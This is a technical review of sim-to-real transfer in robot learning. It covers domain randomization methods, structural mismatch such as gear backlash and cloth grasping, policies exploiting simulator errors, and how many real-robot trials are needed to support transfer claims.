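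At first, the real arm missed the hole with its swinging peg. After two rounds, with three real runs each, it succeeded in 90% of 20 trials. After one round on the drawer task, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials. SimOpt needs only the peg's position and the joint angles from the real runs, not a reward or a measurement of the rope's stiffness. But it needs a lot of computing, since each update used 9,600 simulated runs.

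*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayRn, a method that uses even less information from the robot. BayRn trains a policy on one set of randomization ranges, runs it on the robot, and records only the return. A statistical model uses these results to predict the real return for untried ranges and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. BayRn then picks a set whose predicted return is high or uncertain and trains again. It never checks whether the simulated robot moves like the real one.

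Muratore and colleagues tested BayRn on two tasks, swinging a pendulum upright with a rotating arm and swinging a ball into a cup with a robot arm. They trained 20 policies per method and ran each one five times on the real machines, for 700 runs in all. Policies trained on data-sheet values without randomization failed completely. On the pendulum, policies trained with fixed ranges usually worked, but their performance varied much more than that of BayRn policies. SimOpt also worked in most cases, but sometimes a bad fit produced a useless policy, whose recordings then made the next fit worse. In the ball task, BayRn policies transferred better than those trained with fixed ranges.

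This doesn't contradict Rizvi and Tomar, because the policies without randomization used data-sheet values rather than values measured on the machine. BayRn also has to train a new policy for every set of ranges it tries, and it can't distinguish a policy that failed to transfer from one that never learned the task.

### Learning the width from a recording

SimOpt and BayRn both run half-trained policies on the robot. Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, avoid this by fitting the distribution to a recording made beforehand, which can come from a person guiding the arm by hand. Their program sets the simulator to a recorded state, applies the recorded action under many different parameter settings, and compares the resulting states with what really happened next. It adjusts both the centre and the spread of each parameter to make the real outcomes as probable as possible. Fickinger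 and colleagues write this as

$$\hat\phi=\arg\max_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\left[P_\xi(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)\right],$$

where $s_i$, $a_i$ and $s_i'$ are a recorded state, the action taken there and the state that followed.

The choice of score determines whether any spread remains. Suppose the same push moves a real puck 8 cm once and 12 cm another time. Minimizing squared error selects a friction that gives 10 cm, and any spread around that value only adds error. Tiboni and colleagues show that fitting a fixed recording by squared error always collapses to a single best setting, because the average error over several settings can't be lower than the error of the best one. Maximizing likelihood instead favors a range of frictions that gives 8 to 12 cm, because that range makes both real outcomes plausible, while both would be very improbable if every simulator gave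 10 cm.

But camera noise alone might have made the puck's movement look different. DROPO therefore has a setting for how much of the difference to attribute to sensor noise. Setting it too low makes the ranges too wide, because DROPO treats noise as varying physics, while setting it too high shrinks the ranges to points. Tiboni and colleagues raise it until the squared error stops falling noticeably, so the width still depends partly on the engineer's judgement.

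DROPO was tested in simulation on a hopping robot whose torso mass was fixed 1 kg too low. DROPO shifted the masses of the other three parts and gave them standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg. Policies trained on this distribution did almost as well as one trained with the correct torso mass, while policies trained on the single best-fitting setting did much worse. In this case, some randomization helped compensate for an error that DROPO couldn't correct.

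The result on a real arm is weaker evidence for randomization. The arm had to push a box with steel bolts on one side and bubble wrap on the other. From one hand-guided recording of about 13 seconds, DROPO produced policies that consistently beat the alternatives and got the box as close as 2 cm to the target. But the fitted ranges were extremely narrow. The mass, for example, had a standard deviation of about 0.1 g around a mean of 1.07 kg. DROPO and the squared-error alternative also placed the box's centre of mass differently, which is a more likely reason for the gap in performance than the width of the ranges.

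### What the guarantees cover

Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as the recording grows, the distribution fitted this way converges to the true parameters with zero spread. Their basic theorem establishes convergence in probability, meaning that large errors become ever less likely. With an additional smoothness condition, they prove that the estimate converges with probability one.

This also removes a weakness of uniform randomization, whose guarantee loosens when few simulators are close to reality. With enough data, most draws from the fitted distribution are close to reality. But the ideal distribution in these theorems has zero width, so they support randomization only while data are scarce. They describe the limit of unlimited data, so they don't help much in deciding whether five minutes of recording is enough.

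The theorems also assume that the simulator can represent the real system and that the recording is enough to determine every parameter. A recording of a box sliding freely to a stop on a level table is enough to determine its friction but not its mass, since a heavier box slows down at the same rate. Fickinger and colleagues show that in such cases the estimate converges to a set of distributions that fit equally well. This set can include a very narrow distribution around the wrong mass, so a narrow fitted range doesn't prove that the recording has determined the parameter. If the simulator can't represent the real system, the method still converges to the best available fit, but that fit may be poor.

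### Estimates, averages and worst cases in linear control

Linear systems allow a more exact comparison of measuring and randomizing. As described earlier, Fujinami and colleagues estimate an unknown linear system from $N$ experiments and then design a controller for the best estimate, for the average over plausible systems, or for the worst of them. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound for the averaging method is

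$$\text{excess cost}\;\le\;\frac{8\,\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}+2\,\mathrm{tr}(VH).$$

$F$ measures how much information one experiment gives about the parameters, $H$ measures how sharply errors in the parameters raise the cost, and $V$ is the variance of the randomization. The first term is the loss from imperfect measurement, and the second is the loss from randomizing widely. A parameter that hardly affects the cost can be randomized widely with little loss.

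Setting $V$ to zero gives the smallest bound, so the theorem alone does not justify randomizing. Fujinami and colleagues keep some spread because they expect it to help when data are scarce, and they set it by the statistical uncertainty of the estimate. The variance then falls as $1/N$, so the two terms shrink together. Four times as many experiments should therefore make the ranges half as wide.

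The bounds hold only once there are enough data. The table shows how the sufficient number of experiments grows with $p$, a measure of how costly the true system is to control:

| Controller designed for | Excess cost with enough data | Sufficient data grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Best possible rate, $1/N$ | $p^{10}$ |
| Average over a range | Same rate, up to a constant | $p^{11}$, times another factor |
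| Worst case in a range | $1/N$, with a less favourable factor | $p^4$ or $1/r^2$, whichever is larger |

$r$ describes how large a region around the true system one suitable controller can stabilize. The proofs therefore show an early advantage only for the worst-case method. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that the true requirement for averaging lies between those of the other two methods.

They give an example in which the state is a single number $x_t$ that follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$ plus noise. The controller applies $u_t=kx_t$, so the system is stable only if $a+k$ lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the true $a$ is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and large corrections are heavily penalized. The best controller for the estimate has $k=-0.0424$. On the real system, the 0.04 error in the estimate makes $a+k$ equal to 1.0076, so the state doubles about every 92 steps and the long-run penalty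 is infinite.

Designing for the largest $a$ in a range prevents this, and a single controller designed this way can handle every value from 0.3 to 1.8. Averaging over a range that extends beyond 1.0424 also rules out the weak controller. But no fixed $k$ can stabilize a range of $a$ wider than 2. The algorithm in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* therefore starts from a controller that stabilizes every sampled system and limits each update so that they all stay stable.

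Fujinami and colleagues tested the three methods on a system with three state variables, using 500 random seeds. Averaging and worst-case design both stabilized it with fewer experiments than the best-estimate method. With more data, averaging came to perform as well as the best-estimate method, while worst-case design improved more slowly. On a pendulum, averaging again did better than the best-estimate method when data were scarce.

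Wider randomization didn't help Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum, even after only five measurement runs. Some caution is worthwhile in the linear system because a small error can lead to an infinite cost. That doesn't explain why the pendulum results differ, but the methods differed too. Fujinami and colleagues used a controller that planned ahead at each step, whereas Rizvi and Tomar trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with randomization ranges set as fixed percentages.

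### Better models with less randomization

On legged robots, engineers have often improved the simulator first and then randomized what remained uncertain. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) worked with Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. With the simulator's simple motor model, a controller could walk well in simulation but make the real robot sink down or fail to lift its feet. They replaced the motor model with one based on the physics of an electric motor. They also simulated the delay in the controller's readings, which was 3 milliseconds for the low-level motor control and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the walking controller. According to He and Xu, randomizing the dynamics wasn't enough on this robot without the better motor model.

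The motors of the larger ANYmal are harder to describe with equations, so Hwangbo and colleagues, in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), trained a neural network on data from the real robot to predict the torque that each command would produce. In the simulator, this *actuator network* drove all 12 joints, while ordinary physics handled the rigid parts of the body. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) lists a stochastic model of those rigid parts as the first step of the method, so the learned motor model supplemented randomization. The resulting policies beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25% and got the robot back on its feet after a fall.

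*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) still uses this combination, training a Unitree Go1 quadruped with an actuator network while varying friction, body mass and several other quantities by 5 to 20%. The team had considerable difficulty with transfer before adding the network. Their ranges are far narrower than those Peng and colleagues used for the pushing arm.

An actuator network models one component, but engineers can also learn a correction for the whole robot. ASAP, a 2025 system for the Unitree G1 humanoid described by He and Xu, first records the real robot's movements. It then learns how to alter the commands in simulation so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, and continues training the policy in the corrected simulator.

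More realistic simulation doesn't always improve transfer. Rizvi and Tomar cite a 2021 study by Truong, Chernova and Batra in which lower-fidelity simulation transferred better for robot navigation. This may be because choosing a route depends little on the exact forces at the feet, so a simple simulator can leave them out and produce more experience in the same time.

A language model can also propose the ranges. In DrEureka, a 2024 system that He and Xu describe, a large language model writes both the reward function and the randomization settings. The results matched human-designed ones, and the system trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no hand-tuned solution existed. This saves engineers time, but a language model's general knowledge of friction doesn't include how worn a particular robot's gears are. He and Xu consider it an open question whether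 the approach extends to safety-critical choices.

### Using a few minutes of robot time

If only a few minutes on the robot are available, it makes sense to start by recording movements that reveal the unknown quantities. A box has to slide to show its friction, and the motors have to reverse to show slack in the gears. If random commands could damage the robot, a person can instead guide it by hand or run an older, safe controller.

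After fitting the simulator to most of the recording, the engineer can test whether it predicts the rest. If it does, the randomization ranges only need to be about as wide as the remaining uncertainty, with more margin where a small error could make the robot unstable. If the simulator can't reproduce even the recordings used to fit it, more data of the same kind probably won't help, and the time is better spent adding a missing motor model or delay. Parameters that the recording couldn't reveal still need ranges set by hand. Saving about three runs for the trained policy is worthwhile, because recordings of its failures can guide another round of fitting, as in SimOpt.

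How wide the randomization should be after measuring also depends on the task. An arm that will push one box across one table can train on values close to the measured ones. A walking robot can use the same few minutes to measure its motors, but it still has to train on many kinds of ground.

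## What happens when the simulator lacks the relevant physics?

A simulator may include friction but set it to 0.5 when the real value is 0.8. Engineers can correct that by measuring friction, or allow for it by randomizing its value. *Structural mismatch* is different because the simulator leaves out a mechanism, so no setting of its parameters reproduces the real behaviour. Rizvi and Tomar consider this the dominant error in real transfer, and give unmodelled friction, slack in gears, delays and contact as examples. Their own pendulum experiment deliberately contained no structural mismatch.

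### A joint with slack in its gears

Suppose a motor turns a joint through gears with two degrees of backlash, so when the motor reverses, it turns two degrees before the link moves. The simulator has adjustable friction but no backlash, so its motor and link always move together.

The controller applies 1 newton-metre of torque for each degree between the motor and its target, so friction of 2 newton-metres stops the simulated joint 2° short. The joint starts at 0° with the slack taken up, moves to 10°, and returns to 0°. To keep the example simple, the real joint has slack but no friction.

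| Joint | Link after moving out | Link after returning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, friction 0 | 10° | 0° |
| Simulated, friction 1 | 9° | 1° |
| Simulated, friction 2 | 8° | 2° |
| Simulated, friction 4 | 6° | 4° |
| Real | 10° | 2° |

The two simulated positions never add up to more than 10° at any friction value, but the real ones add up to 12°. Fitting friction to the real data gives a value of 1, which leaves both simulated positions off by a degree. Randomizing friction from 0 to 4 produces the real 10° outward move in one simulator and the real 2° return in another, but no single simulator produces both.

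Memory doesn't solve the problem, because after an accurate outward move, an adaptive policy would infer that the joint has no friction and predict an accurate return. If the only angle sensor is on the motor, it will read 0° while the link is still at 2°.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, put this in general terms. They show that randomizing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque $\tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(s;\xi)$ at the joints, where $s$ is the robot's state and $\xi$ the parameter setting. The simulator's equations limit which torque functions are possible. If $\tau_{\mathrm{gap}}(s)$ is the extra torque that would make the simulator match reality, randomization can cover the gap only if

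$$\tau_{\mathrm{gap}}\in\{\tau_{\mathrm{DR}}(\cdot\,;\xi):\xi\in\Xi\},$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of all available settings. This is the assumption, built into the theorems on latent MDPs, that reality is one of the simulators.

Even a fairly detailed friction model can fail this test. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) models wheel friction as

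$$\tau_{\mathrm{friction}}=-C_1\dot\phi-C_2\,\mathrm{sgn}(\dot\phi),$$

with randomized constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. This torque depends only on the wheel's present speed $\dot\phi$, whereas the effect of backlash depends on which side of the gap the gear teeth last touched. The same work describes backlash as very difficult to capture in a simple formula and uses learned motor models.

Engineers can sometimes add the missing mechanism, as the Dactyl team did for the robot hand's tendons. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) represents backlash as a dead band. The simulated connection between two parts stays loose while they are slightly out of line, then stiffens smoothly as the misalignment grows. Engineers can measure or randomize the width of the band like any other parameter.

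Researchers can test whether a model's structure is the problem by holding the parameters fixed and changing only the structure. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares three models of one robot leg in this way. All three use the same measured motor parameters and follow the same test movement as the real leg, so any difference between their errors comes from how they represent the leg.

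### Cloth

Cloth is much harder to simulate than a gear. It can fold in countless ways, touches itself and the gripper at many points, and has properties that a camera can't show. Matas, James and Davison trained an arm on three cloth tasks in simulation, starting from 20 demonstrations per task (*Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Deformable Object Manipulation*, 2018). They randomized textures, lighting, camera position, and the cloth's size and position, then ran 30 real trials of each task without further training.

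| Task | Grasped | Within 15 cm | Within 10 cm | Within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel up to a tape mark | 90% | 90% | 77% | 43% |
| Folding a face towel diagonally | 67% | 53% | 40% | 20% |

In the third task, draping a towel over a hanger, the robot succeeded in 47% of trials. He and Xu summarize the three results as roughly 90%, 40% and 47%, but the first figure is based on an error tolerance of 15 cm and the second on only 10 cm. With a 10 cm tolerance for both folding tasks, the success rates are 77% and 40%.

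Much of the loss came from grasping, which the simulator couldn't reproduce. The simulated fingers either passed through the cloth or pushed it away, so Matas and colleagues wrote a rule that tied the cloth to the fingertips whenever they closed near it. They made the rule fail at random 5% of the time to give the policy practice with missed grasps. The real gripper had a vertical margin of only about 1 cm, because it couldn't close if it went too low and missed the cloth if it stayed too high. Of the 16 failures on the hanger task, seven were failed grasps and seven were towels that fell after the robot had draped and released them.

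The real cloth was also much stiffer than the simulated cloth, so imprecise movements crumpled it more easily. A wrongly set parameter may partly explain the difference in stiffness, but the mismatch in the grasp was structural. The simulator did not model how fabric bunches between two fingers, and varying the towel's colour or size does not add that behaviour.

Later projects made more progress by changing what they transferred. According to He and Xu, Seita and colleagues (2020) generated demonstrations of pulling fabric corners in simulation, using a simple program with access to the fabric's exact state. A policy trained to imitate them from randomized colour and depth images spread real fabric over 83–95% of the target area across 180 trials. Ganapathi and colleagues (2021) transferred a network that matches points on one piece of fabric with points on another, and averaged 80.3% success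 over ten tasks. Ha and Song (2022) transferred a flinging motion in which the robot stretches the cloth and throws it open. After further training on the real robot, flinging covered more than four times as much area as a slower method.

He and Xu conclude that more aggressive randomization helped least, though they caution that the projects share no benchmark and can't be ranked. Flinging a cloth may work partly because air and momentum spread it, so the policy doesn't have to predict each fold.

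*From Prediction to Action* (2026), a study of rope-like objects, defines actions relative to the rope instead of the robot, so a policy trained with one simulated arm can run on a different real one. The real tests combine three levels of stiffness with a smooth and a rough surface, and each method gets 60 attempts. Unlike the earlier cloth tests, tests that vary the material systematically can show which properties cause failures.

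### Touch and contact

Touch depends on details that simulators usually omit, such as fine surface texture and the rapid changes in force when two stiff objects meet. He and Xu expect randomization to work less well for touch than for vision, but they found no controlled study that tests this. One alternative, which resembles image translation, uses tactile sensors that photograph a soft pad as it deforms. Church and colleagues (2022) converted the real photographs into the style of the simulated ones before giving them to the policy.

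*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which studies force-based grasping with a robot hand, adds physics instead. It combines a fast touch simulation, a calibration that converts motor current to torque, and a motor model with randomized uncertainty. It attributes manipulation's lag behind walking to limits in tactile sensing and motor modelling.

Another option is to make contact errors less harmful. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Dynamic Compliance Tuning for Industrial Insertion* (2023) did this in the controller, which adjusts how readily the robot's arm yields to force as it fits pegs into tight holes. Both learned parts of the system were trained entirely in simulation and worked on a range of real insertion tasks, although the planned contact force could be unrealistic for some of them.

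Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, put the flexibility in the gripper. The policy learned to pick up and lift objects in a simulator where everything was rigid, with domain randomization in training. The team at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, then ran the same policy with a rigid gripper and with a compliant one. When they raised the table by 6 mm, these were the results:

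| Gripper | Achieved a lift | Triggered a safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

Flexibility reduces the force that a positioning error produces. If a gripper pushes 6 mm too far and resists with 20 newtons per millimetre, it presses on the table with 120 newtons. At 1 newton per millimetre, the force is only 6 newtons. (These stiffness values are illustrative.)

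The compliant gripper made the simulator less accurate, because the simulated gripper couldn't bend, but it improved the real result. A large mismatch can therefore be harmless if it makes the task more tolerant of error. A raised table could also be addressed by varying table height in the simulator, which is easy to do, so the experiment is more useful for showing that hardware can compensate for a small error that remains after randomization.

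### Can random disturbances replace missing physics?

The Dactyl team applied random forces to the simulated block to represent effects they hadn't modelled. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested whether such forces could replace parameter randomization. They trained a seven-joint arm to reach a point, push a puck, and slide an object across a tilting plate. One version randomized between 31 and 67 parameters, and the other added random forces in 7 to 13 dimensions. Setting the parameter ranges took several days, while setting the forces took a few hours.

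| Training, without memory | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Falls while sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |

The results come from 21 real trials per method for reaching and pushing but only seven for sliding, so a 14% success rate in sliding is one success. In pushing, the policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of simulated trials, so part of its disadvantage came from not learning the task well in simulation. Reaching is a clearer test of transfer because both methods succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials. Valassakis and colleagues limited the tuning for each task and conclude only that random forces did no worse than the other methods.

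Their forces were independent at every step and averaged zero, so they mostly cancelled out. A hundred pushes of size 1, each randomly forward or backward, typically add up to about 10, while a hundred in the same direction add up to 100. Training with such forces can prepare a policy for brief, irregular disturbances, such as a puck catching on a rough patch. It gives much less practice against a steady pull, or one that changes with the robot's pose.

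Cha and colleagues therefore generated the disturbances with random neural networks, much like the random network adversary OpenAI used for the Rubik's cube. Within an episode, the same state always produces the same disturbance, so the policy encounters consistent but unfamiliar physics. Unlike OpenAI, Cha and colleagues used the networks in place of nearly all the parameter randomization.

They tested the method with a controlled structural mismatch. After training a simulated full-sized humanoid, they added a spring to every joint, an effect that none of the training simulators included. The commanded speed was 0.8 m/s:

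| Training | Normal joints | Joints with springs |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.42 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The random networks helped, but the robot still lost more than half its speed. One reason may be the size of the disturbance. The springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so bending a joint by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) produced 50 newton-metres of torque, the most the networks applied in training. The policy trained with random parameters was also slow on normal joints, so it is a weak baseline.

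On a simulated course with soft, uneven ground and altered feet, all three policies trained with random parameters fell within six seconds. Two of the three trained with random forces fell within a minute, and none of those trained with random networks did. On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on the laboratory floor, but on a 6 cm gym mat every policy trained with random parameters fell, some trained with random forces succeeded, and all those trained with random networks succeeded.

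A disturbance is a good substitute for a missing physical effect when it pushes the robot in roughly the same way, with similar size, duration and dependence on the state. Disturbances can approximate soft ground and springy joints fairly well. They are a poor substitute in cloth grasping, because the policy has to learn where the fabric will hold, and random pushes contain no information about that. They also can't supply a missing touch signal.

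### Choosing parameters for the task

In a simulator with missing physics, the parameters that best match the real motion may not produce the best policy. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai et al., 2023) gives an example from pushing bottles across a table. In an idealized model, the distance a bottle slides doesn't depend on its mass. The two real bottles had the same dimensions but different masses, and they consistently slid different distances.

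AdaptSim chooses simulator parameters by how well the resulting policy does the task. It first uses simulated targets to learn how to adjust the parameters based on a policy's attempt. It then runs the policy a few times on the real robot, adjusts the parameters, continues training the policy in simulation, and repeats. BayRn also optimizes real-world performance, but it must learn which parameters work from real trials alone.

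In four simulated pendulum tests outside the usual parameter ranges, AdaptSim always earned a higher reward than conventional fitting, even though conventional fitting matched the target's motion more closely. In the third test, AdaptSim earned 0.95 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.23 for conventional fitting. When a real robot had to scoop up thin slices of toy cucumber, conventional fitting modeled the slices as cylinders, which is close to their true shape, and the resulting policy failed completely. AdaptSim modeled them as ellipsoids, and its policy kept the spatula on the table longer before lifting and succeeded in three of five trials.

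The joint with backlash shows why a wrong value can help. Setting friction to 2 makes the return position exactly right, which is enough if only that position matters. But it also makes the outward position wrong by two degrees, so it would hurt in a task that depends on both movements. Ren and colleagues leave adaptation for several tasks at once to future work. Their method also did no better than the alternatives at scooping real Brussels sprouts, which behaved too differently from anything in its simulated training.

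### How policies exploit simulator errors

Randomization stops a policy from exploiting a simulator error only if enough of the simulators lack the error. Suppose an ordinary way of lifting a box gets a reward of 80 in every simulator. Another method wedges the box against a finger in a way that real contact wouldn't allow. It gets 100 in simulators that wrongly allow this and 20 in the others. If half the simulators have the error, wedging averages 60, so the policy learns the ordinary lift. If they all have it, wedging averages 100 and the policy learns to wedge, however widely the other parameters vary.

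Randomization therefore discourages a policy from exploiting a simulator error only if some of the variations make the exploit fail. Random forces can help if the exploit requires precise positioning, but not if it still works when the robot is pushed around. More training can make the problem worse by giving the policy more chances to find the error.

*SPiDR* reports that policies trained with domain randomization met their safety limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on a physical model race car and a four-legged robot. SPiDR adds a penalty where several randomized simulators predict different outcomes, which steers the policy away from those situations. Policies trained with this penalty met the limits on both machines.

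Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect warning, because simulators that all lack backlash can make the same wrong prediction. But in a simulated race-car test where the training simulator lacked some relevant effects, SPiDR was still the only method tested that met the limit. Its greater caution may have kept the car out of situations where the missing effects mattered.

*IDEA* (2026) points out that an adaptive policy can respond to missing physics only after the robot has begun to behave unexpectedly. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) proposes detecting when the dynamics have changed too much for reliable operation and then stopping, although stopping is easier for an arm above a table than for a humanoid in mid-stride. The method's statistical guarantees require no assumption about the size or form of the mismatch, so they can apply even when nobody knows what the simulator left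 out.

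## How strong is the evidence for transfer to real robots?

A robot that works after training with randomization might also have worked without it, as a four-legged robot did in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*. Researchers can credit randomization only if they train policies with and without it, keep everything else the same, and run them all on the same robot.

### What has to stay the same

A comparison isolates the effect of randomization only if the policies share the same learning algorithm, network and inputs, and their simulators have the same calibration. Peng and colleagues did little calibration for their pushing arm, so their result doesn't show how much randomization would add to a well-calibrated simulator. The Dactyl comparison measures that added benefit, because all its policies were trained in a calibrated simulator.

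Computing time is harder to match between randomized and unrandomized policies. With randomization, Dactyl needed over thirty times as much simulated practice to reach the same performance. If both policies get only the smaller amount, the randomized one is barely trained. If both train until they reach the same score, the randomized policy's extra practice might explain any better result. Giving both the larger amount avoids this problem, but long training in a single simulator can teach a policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Researchers can check for that by also testing an earlier version of the unrandomized policy.

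The real trials also have to use the same conditions for every policy. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) sets out a protocol, which Abuelsamen (2026) summarizes in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands. Under this protocol, researchers write down what counts as success before they start, and someone else scores the trials. Every policy starts from the same positions, and the policies take turns within one session. The people running them don't know which policy is which.

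### What ten trials can show

Suppose a policy succeeds in 6 of 10 real trials. Its long-run success rate could be quite far from 60%. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}=\frac{0.792\pm0.359}{1.384},$$

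or about 31% to 83%. Even ten successes in ten trials leave a true rate of 72% plausible, according to a table of these intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

Now suppose that one policy really succeeds 60% of the time and another 80%. With ten trials each, the worse policy will tie with or beat the better one in about 22% of experiments. The standard formula for the number of trials per policy is

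$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 60% and 80%, the answer is 82 trials per policy. Telling 60% from 70% takes about 356, as *Physical AI* notes. It adds that trials with the same set-up or operator may not be independent, in which case even more are necessary.

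Better designs need fewer trials. Abuelsamen calculates that if both policies face the same starting positions and get different outcomes in 30% of them, 57 pairs of trials are enough to detect a 20-point difference, for a total of 114 trials instead of 164. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) scores partial progress and stops testing once the evidence is strong enough. Abuelsamen cites a difference that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but took only 18 with graded scores.

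Few experiments come near these numbers. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report tests on a real robot, and 19 of those don't give the number of trials. Among papers that give the number of trials per condition, the most common number is ten.

Ten trials can still be enough when the effect is large. The memoryless policy of Peng and colleagues succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials with randomization (interval 39% to 86%) and in 0 of 10 without it (0% to 28%). These intervals don't overlap, so the benefit of randomization is unlikely to be due to chance. The policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials (73% to 96%). This overlaps with the first interval, so the benefit of memory is less certain.

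These intervals also don't include variation between training runs. A hundred trials measure one policy's performance well, but repeating the training with a different random seed might produce a better or worse policy. Researchers must train several policies to measure this variation. Muratore and colleagues trained 20 for each method.

### How He and Xu graded 185 claims

In their November 2026 survey, He and Xu graded one transfer claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers by the kind of comparison used to support it. The claims cover transfer from simulation as well as from other tasks, other robots, people and web data. In each, a component such as a policy or a set of training data carries over to the robot.

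| Grade | Comparison in the paper | All claims | Simulation to reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None | 1 | 0 |
| E1 | With published results, or with a system that differs in hardware, protocol or training budget | 3 | 3 |
| E2 | The team ran the alternative itself, but more than the transferred component differed | 36 | 6 |
| E3 | Only the transferred component differed | 130 | 31 |
| E4 | As E3, with the number of trials or seeds and a measure of dispersion | 15 | 3 |

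In total, 145 claims (78%) isolated the transferred component, and 15 of those included information about the spread of results, such as a confidence interval or separate results for each seed. Some of the other teams may have repeated their experiments without reporting the spread.

He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185 claims. They define a replication as a rerun of the same comparison, under matched or closely similar conditions, by a group that shares no author with the original study. They count a test on a new robot or task as an extension, which would include NVIDIA's test of automatic domain randomization on a different robot hand.

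He and Xu chose the papers to cover particular mechanisms, so they warn that the percentages don't represent the field. One person did the primary grading, and the graded papers date from July 2026 or earlier. The grades measure only how well the comparison isolates its cause. A simulated experiment can get an E4 and a more informative test on a real robot an E3, so the 34 well-controlled sim-to-real claims may not all show a large benefit on hardware.

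### Videos, worn hardware and home laboratories

A video of a robot succeeding shows that success is possible, but not how often it happens. A team that films ten attempts by a policy with a 20% success rate has an 89% chance of recording at least one success. OpenAI's robotic hand succeeded no more than 20% of the time on the full Rubik's cube scramble. According to He and Xu, humanoid robots have the most publicized claims and the least verifiable evidence, since developers describe several prominent systems only in brief documents called model cards.

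Written results can be selective too. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that estimates from a few trials are sensitive to which trials researchers include. Success rates also depend on how success is defined. One paper in Abuelsamen's survey requires the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation.

Robots also change between tests, as the later decline of the 2018 block-turning policy showed. If a team tests the old method one month and the new one the next, such changes can look like an effect of the method. Alternating between the two methods during testing spreads the wear over both.

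Most teams test their robot in the laboratory where they built it. If engineers adjust the randomization ranges after each failure on one robot, they fit the ranges to that robot, its floor and its lighting, so a final test there may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest how much the setting can matter. They trained models on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same robot, and the best model succeeded in 93.6% of trials on a two-armed robot. When local evaluators at many different sites made up the tasks and the systems had no such demonstrations to train on, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category. The tasks also differed, so the setting explains only part of the drop.

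Another laboratory can't easily repeat a physical experiment, because it needs the same robot and even robots of the same model differ slightly. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) says that recreating a scene's exact structure, textures and camera positions is very difficult. Its comparison with reality covered one task, putting a carrot on a plate.

The published description may also be wrong. Abuelsamen found that the released code contradicts the text in eight of the 63 papers with readable code. One of the eight, on spinning pens with a robot hand, describes random disturbance forces during training, but its released settings turn them off. The team may have trained with different settings from the ones it released, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess whether to apply the forces.

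The time needed for real trials is another obstacle. Abuelsamen's proposed protocol needs 942 real trials, some with unfamiliar objects, to compare two policies on three tasks. At a minute each, the trials would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring.

### Shared test sites

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to recreate a scene, because only the two runs being compared have to match. An evaluator sets up any task, runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting conditions, and says which did better without knowing which is which. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons of seven general-purpose policies. Running every policy on every task gave a reference ranking, and the combined ranking from these comparisons was closer to it than the ranking from conventional testing at one site.

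In September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues made 5,699 comparisons between systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. To see whether the results depended on the sites, they repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. For two kinds of robot, the two rankings agreed on which system was better in about 85% of pairs. For a third kind, a low-cost arm, they agreed in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

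*AutoEval* (2025) automates resetting and scoring on a real robot arm. According to Abuelsamen, it completed about 850 trials in 24 hours, and people had to step in only three times.

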